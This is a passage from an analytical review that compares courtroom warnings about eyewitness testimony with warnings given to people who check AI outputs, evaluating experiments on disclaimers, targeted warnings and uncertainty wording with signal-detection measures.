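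A disclaimer that raised d′ would refute the prediction. AI experiments can measure a change in d′ far more precisely than mock trials can, because each participant can judge many outputs. When Papailiou and colleagues tested New Jersey's *Henderson* instruction, 335 people gave one verdict each, so the margin of error on the change in d′ was about 0.7. If 300 people each judged ten right and ten wrong outputs, the margin would be about 0.17, assuming independent decisions and the acceptance rates in the worked example. Finding no gain in an experiment of that size would be much stronger evidence for the prediction than finding none in a mock trial.

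### 2. Stated trust will move more than decisions

Several groups of mock jurors learned to see the weaknesses of an identification but didn't change their verdicts to match. In the same way, people who read a warning about an AI system may rate it as less trustworthy but still accept the same outputs. Researchers often have the data to check this. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments recorded both people's own ratings and their behaviour.

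The prediction fails if warnings typically shift decisions at least as much as ratings, with both measured on a common scale such as standard deviations. It is one of the weaker predictions because the *Henderson* instruction moved verdicts by about half a standard deviation in the experiment by Papailiou and colleagues.

### 3. Guidance on judging a particular output will do more than a reminder

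The instructions that made mock jurors more sensitive to the quality of testimony taught them how to judge a witness. Even a short warning about witnesses who talk to each other lowered belief only in the witness who had changed her account. These findings suggest that guidance on how to judge an AI's output will make people more sensitive to its quality than a general reminder that AI can be wrong. A fair test would give one group the guidance and another group a reminder of the same length, then compare their sensitivity.

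The test should also include errors that the guidance does not cover. The I-I-Eye experiment, which produced the best courtroom result, included no such errors. An overseer who has learned to check citations may become more willing to accept a badly reasoned answer if its citations are correct. Suppose the guidance covers half of a system's errors and cuts acceptance of those from 80 percent to 40 percent, but raises acceptance of the rest from 80 percent to 95 percent. Overseers would then accept about 68 percent of all wrong outputs, compared with 60 percent if acceptance of the uncovered errors had stayed at 80 percent.

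### 4. Training will help only where it teaches usable signs of error

Knowing how memory works did not help experts judge witnesses who had all watched the same crime, and training about AI can fail in the same way. An overseer who understands why language models invent facts still has to work out which facts are invented. To do that, the overseer needs a sign that they can observe and that differs between right and wrong outputs.

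Such signs can disappear. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a meeting in October 2026 at which US judges and lawyers discussed deepfakes, which are convincing fabrications made with AI. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, told them that people cannot tell media made by recent models from authentic media. The law professor Daniel Capra has proposed eight grounds for suspecting a fake, and by Brinsa's count at most two concern anything a person can see or hear in the item itself. The others include missing metadata and gaps in the record of who held the file. If Norder is right, teaching people to inspect a picture will do little, but teaching them to trace its origin may still work.

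The prediction would be wrong if a lecture on automation bias raised d′ without teaching any signs of error, or if training that taught valid, visible signs didn't raise it. Researchers have to establish beforehand that the signs separate right outputs from wrong ones. Otherwise, they could explain away any training that didn't raise d′ by calling the signs unusable.

### 5. A confident manner will keep its influence after a warning

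Researchers could test this prediction by presenting the same AI answers in confident and hesitant wording, with and without a brief warning. The prediction is wrong if the warning shrinks the difference in how often people accept the confident and hesitant versions.

The main support comes from Helm and Chen, who tested two short instructions and found no detectable change in how people used confidence. The p-values of their four tests ranged from 0.34 to 0.93.

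But confidence did not have a consistent influence in their experiment. When the thief was white, greater confidence made participants more likely to believe mistaken witnesses and less likely to believe correct ones. When he was Black, it made them more likely to believe correct witnesses and had no significant effect on belief in mistaken ones. Longer expert testimony has also persuaded jurors to rely less on confidence, and sometimes to rely on it too little. The prediction therefore applies only to brief warnings and has modest support.

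### 6. Fixed warnings will mislead as systems change

Courts told jurors for years that a witness's confidence meant little, and were slow to change this advice when the research changed. AI systems change much faster than human memory does. A general warning may prompt too much doubt once a system has improved, since the same caution is much harder to justify at 99 percent accuracy than at 90. A targeted warning may describe errors the new version no longer makes and omit its current ones.

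The prediction would be wrong if overseers with an outdated warning judged the new version as accurately as overseers with a current one. This might happen because their own experience with the system outweighed the warning. Less encouragingly, it might happen because neither group acted on its warning, so the outdated one had no chance to mislead.

### How jurors and overseers differ

Others have compared machines with witnesses for other purposes. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin calls people "the most complex machines of all". He proposes extending the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to what an AI "told" them. The National Academies make the reverse comparison, treating the eyewitness as a biological "instrument" whose accuracy depends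 on how it works and how people use it. These comparisons help courts decide what evidence to admit and how to assess it. Whether warnings work the same way for AI and witnesses is a separate question, and several differences between the two affect the answer.

Overseers, unlike jurors, make many decisions and discover some of their errors, which makes predictions 1 and 6 less secure. Someone who has learned where a system fails may need only a reminder to look there, and may notice when the warning is out of date. But experience can also teach people to ignore a warning. If a system is right 99 percent of the time, about 60 percent of overseers will see no errors in their first fifty outputs. Feedback can also be lopsided, because an accepted error may cause trouble later, while nobody may ever learn that a discarded output was correct. Overseers who learn only from the errors they accepted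 could become more skeptical even without a warning.

Jurors in criminal trials must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, so a warning pushes them in a direction the law already favours. Many overseers face the opposite default, because accepting an output takes one click and rejecting it takes extra work. Of the two outcomes that prediction 1 allows, no change is therefore more likely for these overseers than for jurors. Prediction 2 is also less certain for overseers, because they can often adjust their response by degrees instead of giving a single verdict, for instance by editing a draft or moving an estimate partway toward the AI's figure.

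Jurors also have to rely on the evidence that the lawyers present, whereas many overseers can check an output for themselves. This is the best reason to expect more from warnings about AI than from warnings about witnesses. Results that contradict prediction 1 are therefore most likely where checks are easy and reliable. Experiments that prevent participants from looking anything up are closer to the jury's situation, so they are a poor guide to jobs where overseers can check outputs.

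The AI may also be right more often than its overseer. Unlike a juror who disbelieves a witness and has no memory of the robbery to use instead, an overseer who rejects an output often substitutes their own answer. At the accuracy rates in the hotel-review data described earlier, if a warning led people to replace ten randomly chosen AI answers with their own, they would get about 3.6 fewer right. This makes a skepticism effect more harmful, but no more or less likely.

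People may also initially trust software more than witnesses. In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), US public defenders described judges who admitted the results of DNA-analysis software because they assumed it was as reliable as traditional DNA testing. Several also thought jurors were unwilling to question anything called DNA evidence. These are the impressions of lawyers for one side. If they are right, people have more to learn from a general warning about software than from one about witnesses, although the warning still would not show them which results to doubt.

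### When jurors have to judge AI evidence

A juror's task is sometimes nearly the same as an overseer's, as when a police officer testifies to a face recognition match. US Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, including any AI tools they rely on. The rule does not clearly cover AI output that a non-expert presents. Bellin gives the example of a victim or police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

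Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding such outputs to the same standards. Under a May 2026 revision by the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests that show a low error rate, only in exceptional circumstances.

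The committee's draft note on the rule also recommends that judges consider warning jurors that machine-generated evidence "is subject to error" and telling them not to assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. The committee is concerned that lawyers cannot cross-examine an AI as they can a human expert.

This is a general warning, so by prediction 1 it should either have no effect or make jurors doubt sound and unsound AI evidence alike. It would also come after the judge had excluded the least reliable evidence, so more of the outputs jurors doubted would be right. In discussing deepfakes, the committee worries that undirected doubt may lead jurors to think they can trust no evidence. It cites a ruling that a judge properly excluded a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message. Nothing connected that demonstration to the messages in the case.

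Courts are beginning to consider new jury instructions on AI, and the Cyberjustice Laboratory, a research group in Montreal, reports a similar worry about them. One model instruction, created by a retired judge with Microsoft Copilot, warns jurors that training data, algorithms and bias may shape AI outputs. Jurors can seldom observe any of these, so under prediction 4 the warning should do little to improve their sensitivity.

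Rule 707 is stalled. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commentators saw no problem that needed solving yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee postponed publishing its revised text for a second round of comments until technology experts had examined it.

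Bellin writes that the proposal "did not survive its public comment period", which is true of the original wording. The revised draft is not listed in U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. If the committee kept its draft warning until then, judges would be using 2026 wording for AI systems from 2029 or later, the situation prediction 6 describes.

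Research on how jurors respond to AI evidence is at an early stage. *Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making* describes a planned experiment in which participants read a trial transcript that relies mainly on an eyewitness, face recognition or other physical evidence. They then give a verdict and answer questions about their trust in technology. *Hypothetical Courtroom* varied whether an expert witness had used AI, the expert's gender and the type of scientific evidence. Neither design includes a warning about AI, so neither can test the predictions.

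The closest link between research on eyewitnesses and research on AI advice is an experiment by Kelso, Grabman and colleagues, in *AI and Eyewitness Testimony*. They asked 1,010 people to judge eyewitness identifications and studied when AI assistance helps people avoid the tendency to believe a highly confident witness less if the witness cites a visible feature of the face than if the witness simply reports recognising it. Participants with AI assistance had to judge two fallible sources, the witness and the AI. Adding a disclaimer about the AI to this design, and varying whether the AI's advice was right, would test prediction 1 on a task much like a juror's.

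## Experiments on general and targeted warnings about AI error

Experiments on warnings about AI have produced conflicting results. Some found no effect, some found that people made fewer errors, and at least one found that a warning lowered trust in AI without significantly changing what people believed. Many did not compare how people responded to right and wrong outputs, so they cannot show whether a warning helped people tell the two apart.

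### The standard ChatGPT label

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a familiar warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three short cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback under ChatGPT's name explaining why the other diagnosis was correct, and could switch. A randomly selected group also saw a prominent label, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

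Students switched in 15.9 percent of cases with the label and 15.3 percent without it. The odds of switching were 1.09 times as high with the label (95% CI 0.46 to 2.59). Given the 15.3 percent rate without the label, this interval corresponds to a rate of about 8 to 32 percent with it. The label could therefore have halved or doubled the influence of the advice without the experiment detecting it, so the paper's title is firmer than its data support.

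The students also relied on ChatGPT very little to begin with. Their average weight of advice was 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it further. The label might reduce reliance more among people who trust the system.

A more basic limit is that the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so a student's choice to switch or not was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The result is consistent with the first prediction from the courtroom research, that general disclaimers will change nothing or lower all acceptance. But the experiment could not have detected the gain in sensitivity that would refute that prediction.

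The label may still have made some students think harder. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60 percent of those shown the label explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51 percent of those not shown it (p = 0.059).

### Warnings that reduced errors

The best evidence for general warnings comes from three experiments by Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants played doctors who diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. After practising with feedback, participants classified 60 samples with a simulated AI's recommendation on the screen, then 25 more without it. The AI was wrong about all ten samples in which one particular colour outnumbered the other by 60 to 40, and right about the other 50.

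In the first experiment, some students read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80 percent were correct, and the rest received no figure. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third also included people who read this warning but never saw a recommendation. The table shows how often each group misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

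| Experiment and group | People | Errors in the first 60 samples | Errors in the last 25, without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1: "20% wrong"** | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| **1: "80% correct"** | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| **1: No figure** | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| **2: General warning** | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| **2: No warning** | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| **3: General warning** | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| **3: No warning** | 84 | 35% | 24% |
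| **3: General warning, no AI** | 78 | 4% | 6% |

Every warned group made fewer errors than the unwarned group in the same experiment, both while the AI was on and after it was turned off. The later errors matter because people who work with a biased system can pick up its bias and repeat it on their own.

The statistical support is weaker than it appears from the table. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group given no figure, but only in the second half of the AI phase. It never differed significantly from the "80% correct" group, so the experiment does not establish that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy. Vicente and Matute cite earlier work by Kim and Song in which either framing made people less likely to accept an AI's suggestions than giving no figure, with no difference between the two framings.

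In the second experiment, the warned group made significantly fewer errors than the unwarned group across the whole task (p = 0.005). But when the researchers repeated the experiment with the same warning, warned and unwarned users made almost the same number of errors while the AI was on.

Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning reduced copying in the third experiment. After the AI was turned off, unwarned users made significantly more errors than people who had never seen its recommendations, while warned users did not. However, the difference between warned and unwarned users (15 percent against 24 percent) was not significant either. The warning also made no detectable difference to how people classified new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, in the two experiments that compared the two groups on this.

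Even with the warning, users in the third experiment misclassified 32 percent of these samples, while people without the AI misclassified 4 percent. The AI helped with samples in which the other colour was ahead by 60 to 40, where its recommendation was correct. Warned users misclassified 5 percent of those, compared with 13 percent for people without the AI. Across both types of sample, warned users made about twice as many errors as people without the AI.

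The mirror-image samples also allow a rough estimate of sensitivity, because they were about as hard to judge. In the second experiment, warned and unwarned users both classified 94 percent of them correctly, in line with the AI. The warning therefore cut acceptance of wrong recommendations from 30 to 17 percent without lowering acceptance of right ones. Sensitivity (d′) was about 2.5 with the warning and 2.1 without it, a gain that the first prediction rules out.

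The third experiment does not support that gain. The same calculation gives a d′ of about 2.1 with the warning and 2.3 without it. Pooling the two experiments leaves a difference of less than 0.2 in favour of the warning. Acceptance of wrong recommendations falls by about 8 points, with a margin of error of about 7. The warning therefore probably prevented some errors, but it is uncertain whether it did so by raising sensitivity.

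### Whether visible errors explain the success

Anyone who looked carefully at a picture could see when the AI was wrong. In earlier experiments with this task, people working alone erred at most 6 percent of the time. Checking took only a glance and nearly always revealed the error, so even a small increase in doubt could help people catch mistakes. The AI's errors also followed a simple pattern that an alert user could learn. Kıyak and colleagues' students had no comparable check, because rereading an ambiguous case could not settle the diagnosis.

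This difference probably explains part of the success. But the AI's errors were just as visible in the third experiment, where the warning did little while the AI was on, so visible errors make it possible for a warning to help but don't guarantee that it will.

Unwarned users generally knew that the AI made mistakes but did not reliably act on that knowledge. In the second experiment, 82 percent of them reported noticing errors, compared with 93 percent of warned users. In the first, students given no figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22 percent on average. The true rate was 17 percent, and both groups given a figure overestimated it by more. The students without a figure still followed the AI's wrong recommendations most often.

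Vicente and Matute argue that organisations may use an AI that is right 83 percent of the time, even for a task that people do almost perfectly, to save time and money or to spare tired staff. They add that people may follow a system against their own judgement because they fear blame for contradicting it. The experiment is therefore relevant to routine work with obvious errors, but less relevant to a radiologist or lawyer whose AI makes errors that take an hour to find.

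### Measuring whether people take the right advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used harder tasks and varied whether the advice was good. They recruited 400 US crowdworkers and assigned about 100 to each version of the advice. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time. Accurate answers earned a small bonus, and the researchers asked participants not to look anything up. In the disclaimer group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know the full context.

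The researchers left out cases in which the advice matched the participant's first answer, since those people had nothing to decide. They then calculated three measures:

- **Relative LLM reliance** is the share of helpful advice that people took. It corresponds to H in the earlier formulas.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of unhelpful advice that people resisted, or 1 − F.
- **The appropriate reliance ratio** is H divided by F. A ratio of 1 means that people took good and bad advice equally often, and a higher ratio means that they took good advice more often.

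For a logic question, taking the advice meant switching to the answer it recommended. For the jars, participants could move their estimates part of the way toward the advised number, so the researchers measured advice-taking with the weight of advice and repeated the analysis with three cut-offs. Advice about a jar counted as helpful if following it improved the participant's estimate, even when the advised number was wrong.

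The ratio is an imperfect measure of sensitivity because it can rise when people only become stricter. In the earlier worked example, the general warning would have raised the ratio from 1.19 to 1.38 without changing d′. Interpreting a higher ratio therefore requires looking at the two shares used to calculate it.

The table shows results with and without the disclaimer. For the jars, people count as taking the advice if they moved more than halfway toward it. The d′ values are calculated from the published shares.

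| | Good advice taken (H) | Bad advice taken (F) | Ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logic, no disclaimer** | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 0.3 |
| **Logic, disclaimer** | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 0.7 |
| **Jars, no disclaimer** | 80% | 61% | 1.32 | 0.6 |
| **Jars, disclaimer** | 74% | 53% | 1.38 | 0.6 |

On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer took less bad advice and slightly more good advice. Greater strictness cannot produce that pattern. The increase in the ratio was significant (p = 0.04) and is the most direct evidence against the first prediction.

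This positive result was the only significant one among twelve tests of the ratio, which covered three interventions and several ways of scoring the tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of tests. By a rough calculation, the gain of 0.4 in d′ has a margin of error of about 0.6. The disclaimer also did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's final answers.

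In the jar task, the disclaimer lowered acceptance of good and bad advice by similar amounts and left d′ unchanged. This looks like a skepticism effect, although neither drop was significant at this cut-off. With a stricter cut-off that counted only people who adopted the advised number almost exactly, adoption of bad advice fell significantly, from 32 to 21 percent. The drop in adoption of good advice, from 47 to 39 percent, was not significant.

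The results may differ between the two tasks because people can reread a logic question and find a flaw in the advice, but cannot count beans hidden in the middle of a jar. That would fit the idea that warnings help when people can find errors by checking. But people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people who didn't, so there is little sign that they checked more. Two questions of each kind are also too few to show which feature of the task mattered.

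People in the disclaimer group did not rate the advice as significantly less accurate, even though some of their decisions changed. This counts mildly against the second prediction, that warnings will change stated trust more than decisions. Their confidence on the logic questions was also better matched to the quality of the advice, rising less after they followed bad advice than after they followed good advice. Neither of the other two interventions, highlighting the model's uncertain words and withholding its final answer, significantly raised the ratio on either task.

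All participants gave an answer before seeing the advice, which may itself have made them think more critically, whereas many overseers see the AI's output first. Bo and colleagues also caution that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer over time, which an experiment of about ten minutes cannot detect.

### A disclaimer in a classroom

Two of the same researchers had earlier worked on *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a trial that gave students in a Canadian university database course a tutor based on GPT-4 for real coursework. The 199 students who completed the assignment first answered a difficult multiple-answer question alone, then could revise their answer with the tutor's help. For some students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check them.

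The tutor often explained this question badly. Students' marks fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 after they used it, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. They had begun the trial with little trust in chatbots, about 3 out of 7, so general distrust did not protect them from being misled.

Of the students who saw disclaimers, 42 percent left their answer unchanged, compared with 36 percent of the others, and the average number of changes was about 1.0 with disclaimers and 1.3 without. The paper concludes that disclaimers "may effectively mitigate" overreliance. If the groups were equal in size, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points. Because the tutor's help tended to make answers worse, any reluctance to use it would have looked like an improvement. To test whether disclaimers helped students tell good advice from bad, the researchers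 would also have needed a question on which the tutor gave good advice.

### Less trust in AI, but the same beliefs

A longer warning can change people's opinion of AI without changing how much AI-generated text influences them. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) showed US adults a one-sided article, mostly written by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Participants then rated their agreement with claims related to the article and their trust in AI-generated information in general.

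The first experiment had 603 participants. One group saw ChatGPT's standard label after the article. The label did not significantly change their trust in AI or their agreement with the claims. Another group first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and make false statements. This group trusted AI less, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced people who received no warning.

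In the second experiment, with 620 participants, the passage was longer and described how AI can invent experts, studies and statistics, as the article had done. The passage again lowered trust, but its effect on agreement was smaller and not significant (p = 0.071). Another message, shown after the article, said that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. This correction significantly reduced agreement, although it was not significantly better than the passage in a direct comparison. Using both reduced agreement most, leaving no statistically detectable influence of the article.

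These results support the second prediction. The warning passages lowered trust by about 0.4 standard deviations in each experiment. They changed agreement by less than 0.1 standard deviations in the first experiment and by about 0.25 in the second.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who distrusted the article still did not know enough economics to see what was wrong with it. The second passage told them that AI invents experts, but an invented professor is hard to tell from a real one without searching for the name. No group read an accurate AI article on the same subject, so the experiments do not show whether the passages would also have made people doubt sound information.

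Studies of labels on news headlines give more direct evidence of a skepticism effect. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which people rated both true and false headlines as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI. These labels are not quite warnings, because they identify the source without mentioning errors. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes a similar pattern in research on misleading media, where warnings seldom remove the influence of false information and sometimes cause general skepticism.

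### When people read a disclaimer as reassurance

Two studies from the summer of 2026 asked people how they respond to disclaimers. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants still considered AI-generated content generally credible when a disclaimer warned that it could be inaccurate or incomplete. They said AI disclaimers influenced them about as much as disclaimers on financial and medical information did. Some took the warning as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. A warning can therefore increase some readers' trust when it is meant to make them more cautious, though a few comments do not show how often this happens.

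The study also found signs that people familiar with AI tools treated repeated warnings at the top of the screen as background text. This lends some support to the idea that users become habituated to permanent disclaimers. Vicente and Matute, by contrast, showed their general warning once, on a separate screen just before the task, which may have made people more likely to read it.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot replies about health problems such as chest pain and rashes. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50 to 89 percent for replies with a disclaimer and from about 41 to 88 percent for replies without one. The researchers did not show the same reply with and without a disclaimer, and the disclaimers' wording varied, so these ranges don't show how much difference a disclaimer made. Participants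 trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice on a seven-point scale, but 36 percent thought one inaccurate reply, about a headache with disturbed vision, was accurate.

### Skepticism, verification and reliance

In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues distinguish skepticism, verification and reliance, which experiments on warnings often conflate. They define skepticism as recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification means checking it against another source, and a person may try this and still miss the error. Reliance means that the answer affects the person's decision. Skepticism in this sense differs from the skepticism effect in signal detection theory, because someone can recognise that one answer needs checking without becoming harder to convince in general.

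The distinction helps explain the results on warnings. Spearing and colleagues made people more doubtful about AI, but their readers could not easily find the errors in the article and still relied on wrong outputs. Vicente and Matute's participants, who classified tissue, could check every recommendation at a glance, yet many followed wrong ones anyway. Better access to evidence might help the readers, but the participants who classified tissue already had the evidence in front of them and would need a different remedy.

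Few experiments measure these steps separately. All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. So when a warning fails, researchers often cannot tell whether people ignored it, did not check the AI's output, or checked and found no errors.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that warnings and labels alone are unlikely to make people rely appropriately on AI advisers. Their low rating of general warnings rests partly on Kıyak and colleagues' null result. Their review does not include Vicente and Matute's experiments, which would make the evidence somewhat more favourable but no less mixed. They also point out that organisations that post a disclaimer usually advertise the system as reliable too, which may cancel the doubt the disclaimer is meant to create.

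### Telling people where a model fails

In their review, Blanchard and colleagues are more hopeful about targeted warnings. Their main example is an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues (2023), who gave people descriptions of the kinds of cases where an AI system tended to fail. According to the review, the descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three domains. This supports the third prediction, that guidance on judging a particular output will help more than a reminder that AI can be wrong.

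Vicente and Matute's task shows why such a description could help so much. The AI erred on only one type of sample, which made up a sixth of the total. If participants had known which type, they could have ignored the AI there and followed it everywhere else. If they had then done as well on those samples as people without the AI, their error rate would have been about 4 percent instead of 32. With only a general warning, they had to discover the pattern themselves. Vicente and Matute did not test a targeted warning, and few real systems have such a simple pattern of errors.

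The evidence for targeted warnings is also much thinner than the evidence for general ones. Blanchard and colleagues call it promising but limited. They note that studies of whether people are more careful with risky subjects, such as medicine, have usually kept the subject the same throughout. Without a less risky subject for comparison, these studies cannot show that the subject made people more careful.

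Targeted warnings also have to be true. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues (2024) in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias. Such a warning could outweigh what people saw of the model's performance. This somewhat supports the sixth prediction, that fixed warnings will mislead as systems change.

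## Experiments on uncertainty and evidence shown with single answers

Unlike a disclaimer, an uncertainty display varies from answer to answer, so it can help overseers tell right answers from wrong ones as well as lower their trust overall. To improve their judgment this way, the AI has to signal doubt mostly when it is wrong, and overseers have to respond by rejecting or checking the answer.

### A good signal and a poor one

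The AI system in the earlier example produces 100 outputs, 90 of them right, and the overseer accepts 95 percent of the right ones and 80 percent of the wrong ones. Suppose the system now flags 20 outputs as uncertain, and the overseer raises the criterion by 1 for those outputs only. The overseer then accepts 74 percent of the right outputs that are flagged and 44 percent of the wrong ones. A good signal might flag eight of the ten wrong outputs and 12 right ones, while a poor signal that flags outputs at random would flag, on average, two wrong ones and 18 right ones.

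| | H | F | d′ | Right outputs rejected (of 90) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No signal** | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| **Good signal** | 0.92 | 0.51 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| **Poor signal** | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 |

The good signal stops 2.9 errors and causes 2.5 needless rejections. The poor one stops 0.7 errors and causes 3.8 needless rejections, a worse trade-off than the general warning in the earlier example. It also lowers d′ slightly, because it makes the overseer strict with some outputs and lenient with others for no good reason. The overseer reacts to flags the same way in both cases, so the whole difference comes from which outputs each signal flags.

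### Whether an AI's doubt tracks its errors

A model can signal doubt most plainly by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and has no penalty for declining. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining when it cannot answer correctly.

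The rate alone is a poor measure of how much a model knows, because a model could reach zero by declining every question. In one ranking by Artificial Analysis, the three lowest rates were 1 percent for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, 12 percent for G9v3-3B and 13 percent for G9v3-39A5B. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67 percent of the questions correctly but did not have one of the three lowest rates.

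A model with a low hallucination rate can still give unreliable answers. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers half of the other 40 incorrectly, and declines the rest. It gives 20 wrong answers, so 75 percent of its answers are right. Another model answers only 10 correctly, answers 11 percent of the other 90 incorrectly, and declines the rest. It gives about 10 wrong answers, so only about half of its answers are right, although its hallucination rate is 11 percent and the first model's is 50 percent.

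The rate also counts only answers and refusals, not displayed confidence, so a model that hedges all its guesses can score the same as one that states them as facts. An overseer would find the first model's errors much easier to spot, provided it did not hedge its correct answers too.

Models also assign a probability to each answer, a finer signal that users seldom see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with how likely people thought an answer was to be right after reading the model's text. The study used three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

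The researchers then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The models' internal confidence gave 75 to 78 percent (d′ of roughly 1.0), and users' ratings gave about 59 to 60 percent (d′ of roughly 0.3). The models' internal confidence tracked their errors fairly well, but little of that information reached users. The gap may differ with current models.

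### Doubt in the wording of an answer

The obvious remedy is to state the uncertainty in the text. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' internal confidence. In their ratings, the 179 participants trusted the "not sure" answers least and the "sure" answers most.

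Participants also trusted longer explanations more. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and the phrase about confidence. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as they scored 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with none. Length is the kind of misleading cue that an overseer may fall back on after a general warning.

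To estimate the effect of wording that reflects a model's internal confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the phrase happened to match that confidence. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from existing data, so no participant used a system whose wording they could learn to rely on.

Matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. When they chose a different answer from the AI, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the AI was right on 39 percent of the same questions. They could tell which answers were doubtful but did not have better ones of their own. A display that helps overseers spot doubtful answers therefore improves their decisions only if they can check the answer, pass it to someone else or leave the question open.

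*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine, which were based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and were right half the time. For one of these groups, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for another, with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the phrases at random, so the phrases did not indicate which answers were wrong.

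First-person doubt lowered agreement with the AI from 81 to 75 percent and raised the accuracy of people's final answers from 64 to 73 percent. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that were not significant. The table splits agreement by whether the AI was right, and its last row shows how often people without AI gave the same answer as the AI.

| | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | d′ |
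|---|---|---|---|
| **AI, no doubt expressed** | 89% | 67% | 0.8 |
| **AI, first-person doubt** | 90% | 52% | 1.2 |
| **AI, impersonal doubt** | 89% | 60% | 1.0 |
| **No AI** | 78% | 35% | 1.1 |

First-person doubt increased sensitivity by reducing overreliance without reducing agreement with right answers. People still agreed with about half of the wrong answers. Those who never saw the AI were as accurate overall as those who saw it express doubt, but the AI was wrong half the time, so they lost little by not having it. The split by correctness was exploratory, so the d′ values are rough.

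Although the doubt was placed at random, it raised sensitivity across the whole first-person group. Within that group, d′ was about 1.3 for answers with the phrase and for answers without it, so the phrase only made people less willing to agree with the answers it introduced. Even when a wrong answer came without the phrase, these people agreed with it only 56 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent in the group that saw no doubt. The phrase seems to have served more as a reminder to check every answer than as a warning about a particular one.

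People's own reports give some support for this. Those in the first-person group said they had searched the internet for 34 percent of the answers with the phrase and 23 percent of those without it. But overall, the group did not search significantly more than the group that saw no expressions of doubt, so checking may be only part of the explanation.

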